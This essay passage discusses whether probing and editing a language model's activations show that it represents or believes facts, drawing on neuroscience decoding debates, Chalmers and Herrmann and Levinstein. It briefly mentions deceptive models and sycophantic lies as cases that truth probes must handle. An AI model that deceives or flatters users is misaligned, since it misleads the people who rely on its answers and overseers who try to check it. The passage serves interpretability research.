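Testing whether a model uses a representation is harder for beliefs than for grammar. If researchers edit the activations so that "people" is represented as singular instead of plural, "is" should become more likely than "are". The effect of changing a belief is harder to predict because it depends on what the model is trying to do. True beliefs help both an honest model and a deceptive one, but the two models give different answers.

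Herrmann and Levinstein consider Harding's condition about misrepresentation redundant here, because anything that marks statements as true or false can mark one wrongly, and switching the marks is already part of testing whether the model uses them.

### The older dispute about brains

Neuroscientists had a similar argument about classifiers trained on brain scans. In *Decoding the Brain*, Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017) argue that the "decoder's dictum" is false. This is their name for the principle that successful decoding is strong evidence of what a pattern of brain activity represents.

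The argument that the brain represents whatever can be decoded from its activity resembles the case for linear probes. If neurons respond to weighted sums of their inputs, a linear classifier does roughly what the next neuron could do, so anything the classifier can decode is in a form the brain could use. Kriegeskorte and Kievit, whom Ritchie and colleagues quote, went further and defined a property as explicitly represented if a linear combination of neural activities can read it out.

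How well a classifier decodes information from brain scans can be a poor guide to how a brain area encodes it. Most neurons in a visual area called V5/MT+ respond to the direction of motion, compared with fewer than half in the primary visual cortex, V1. Yet classifiers decode motion better from scans of V1. In one study, their accuracy was 86% for V1 and 65% for V5/MT+. This is probably because V1 responds more strongly to some directions than to others, a bias that appears in the scans but has little to do with how V1 encodes motion. Classifiers can also miss information that an area does encode. They could not identify individual faces from scans of certain areas in monkeys' brains, although recordings from single neurons there showed that information clearly.

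Decoding can also succeed when the researcher is wrong about which code the system uses. *Inferential Pitfalls in Decoding Neural Representations* describes a simulation that decoded the binary form of numbers from features of their decimal form, which was possible because a systematic mapping connects the two. Similarly, nonlinear probes could recover Othello's colour labels from activations that encode "mine" and "theirs".

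Only part of this criticism applies to language models. A measurement artefact like the one in V1 can't explain a probe's success, because a probe receives the same numbers as the model's next layer. Each point in a typical brain scan, by contrast, covers more than two millimetres in every direction and blurs together many neurons. But Ritchie and colleagues also call linear classifiers "informationally greedy" because they exploit any difference between the conditions, and this objection does apply, since truth probes have exploited sentence form.

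They don't think a correlation between decoding and behaviour settles the matter either, since a brain region can carry information that the brain doesn't use but that correlates with information it does use. They would give more weight to a psychological model that predicts behaviour from the arrangement of the activity. In two studies, people categorised an object faster when its activity pattern lay further from the classifier's boundary, which connects the decoded arrangement to a decision the brain made. Kriegeskorte and Douglas (2019) also tie representation to the function of a pattern of activity. Researchers can test that function more directly in language models by changing the activity and observing the result.

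### From concepts to beliefs

Even a state that meets all these criteria may not be a belief. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) distinguishes concepts, such as Lima, from propositions, such as "Lima is in Peru", and both from attitudes to a proposition, such as believing, wanting or supposing. A system that represents an earthquake might believe that one has happened or have one as its goal, and the two cases call for very different responses.

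Detecting a proposition takes more than detecting the concepts in it. Suppose a text says that Greg lives in Italy and Ana lives in Peru. Probes for names and countries would detect all four concepts but not who lives where. Chalmers describes a method by Feng and colleagues that adds a probe to detect which name and country belong together. This probe relies on the activations for a matching name and country having similar values in a particular set of dimensions.

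Chalmers notes that many theories of mental content rely on information (what causes a state), use (what the state causes), or both. Probes provide evidence about information, and edits provide evidence about use. He considers use alone too weak in the case of a well-known edit to the language model GPT-J. Researchers changed a middle layer to make the model complete "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome". The edited model also produced advice to fly to Rome to see the tower. But it did not complete "Rome has a tower called" with "The Eiffel Tower", so the edit had changed only some of the outputs that should follow from the tower being in Rome.

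He finds the combination of probing and editing in Othello more convincing, and says it strengthens the case that the system has an attitude whose content is the state of the board. He proposes a broad category for such cases, "generalized propositional attitudes", which don't require a mind. Even a thermostat has them, because it represents the temperature as 60 degrees and has a goal of 70 degrees. In this sense, Othello-GPT can have a model of the board whether or not it believes anything.

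Chalmers also distinguishes active judgments from stored beliefs. A sleeping person still believes that Paris is the capital of France. In a neural network, he places active judgments in the activations and stored beliefs in the weights. A probe on activations can therefore miss a fact the model has learned if the current input doesn't activate it. Each probe also tests only the proposition its researchers chose, so probing can't reveal attitudes nobody thought to look for.

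### How much should the words require?

One can reasonably hold that decoding with good controls is enough to say that a model represents a fact. If a linear probe beats a strong baseline, fails on arbitrary labels and works on new kinds of input, the information must be in a form that a simple later computation could use. That is enough for some purposes, since a probe that reliably flags false statements is useful even if the model never uses the same information. Interventions can also mislead, because a model may contain spare copies of a fact or dormant pathways. Harding accepts that representation comes in degrees and that the threshold should depend on what one wants to explain. Sion recommends stating in advance which rival explanations a test can exclude and the strongest claim a positive result would allow.

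The weakness of this position is that information the model never uses can't explain what the model does. Ravichander and colleagues' networks contained information about a verb's tense even when tense had been constant throughout training, so saying that they represent tense would not help to predict their answers.

An opposing view is that no internal readout can establish knowledge. The philosopher Donald Davidson attributed beliefs on the basis of behaviour alone, and decision theorists derive them from a person's preferences. On such accounts, someone who knows that Lima is in Peru can say which country Lima is in, book a flight there and correct a friend's mistake about it. The models that Elhelo and colleagues studied often stated a fact when asked in one format but not in another, which counts against knowledge in this sense whatever a probe finds.

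Herrmann and Levinstein reply that a language model's behaviour offers much less evidence than a person's. Researchers can test people's beliefs by offering them bets, but a model cannot collect its winnings and may not care about money. But researchers can inspect and change every number inside a model. Herrmann and Levinstein also reject the argument that a model knows nothing because it only predicts words. Evolution selected people for reproducing, and they came to track the truth in some areas because doing so helped them reproduce.

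Consistent behaviour is a more persuasive requirement for knowledge than for representation. People use "knows" to predict what someone will do in many situations, so the word fits poorly when a model can use a fact in only one question format. But a representation may serve a single process, as Othello-GPT's representation of the board does when the model predicts moves.

### The criteria applied

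Herrmann and Levinstein designed coherence and uniformity for beliefs, so both need adapting for boards and coordinates. On a board, coherence means the readings of all the squares fit together. If 99.6% of squares are read correctly, a board has on average 64 × 0.004 = 0.26 misread squares, so at least 74% of boards are read correctly on every square. Uniformity means one readout works on both players' turns.

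The New York probes find so little beyond spelling that they give researchers no clear direction to edit. Use and misrepresentation therefore remain untested, though a different probe might find more.

| Criterion | Othello board (mine/theirs) | Truth of statements about cities | New York City coordinates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information and accuracy | Met | Met | Failed: no clear gain over spelling |
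| Coherence | Met: most boards correct on every square | Met for "not", "and" and "or"; failed when probes moved from two-city to five-city lists | Untested |
| Uniformity | Met: the same readout works on both players' turns | Met across five types of truth; failed on sycophantic lies | Failed: close to guessing on a new borough |
| Use | Met: edits change the moves as the rules predict | Met for true-or-false answers; untested for advice | Untested |
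| Misrepresentation | Met: edited boards lead to the predicted illegal moves | Met for true-or-false answers, unless the edits only favour one word | Untested |

The Othello results all concern one small network and one kind of label. The results for cities come from different probes, layers and models, so they do not show that any one truth direction meets all the criteria marked as met.
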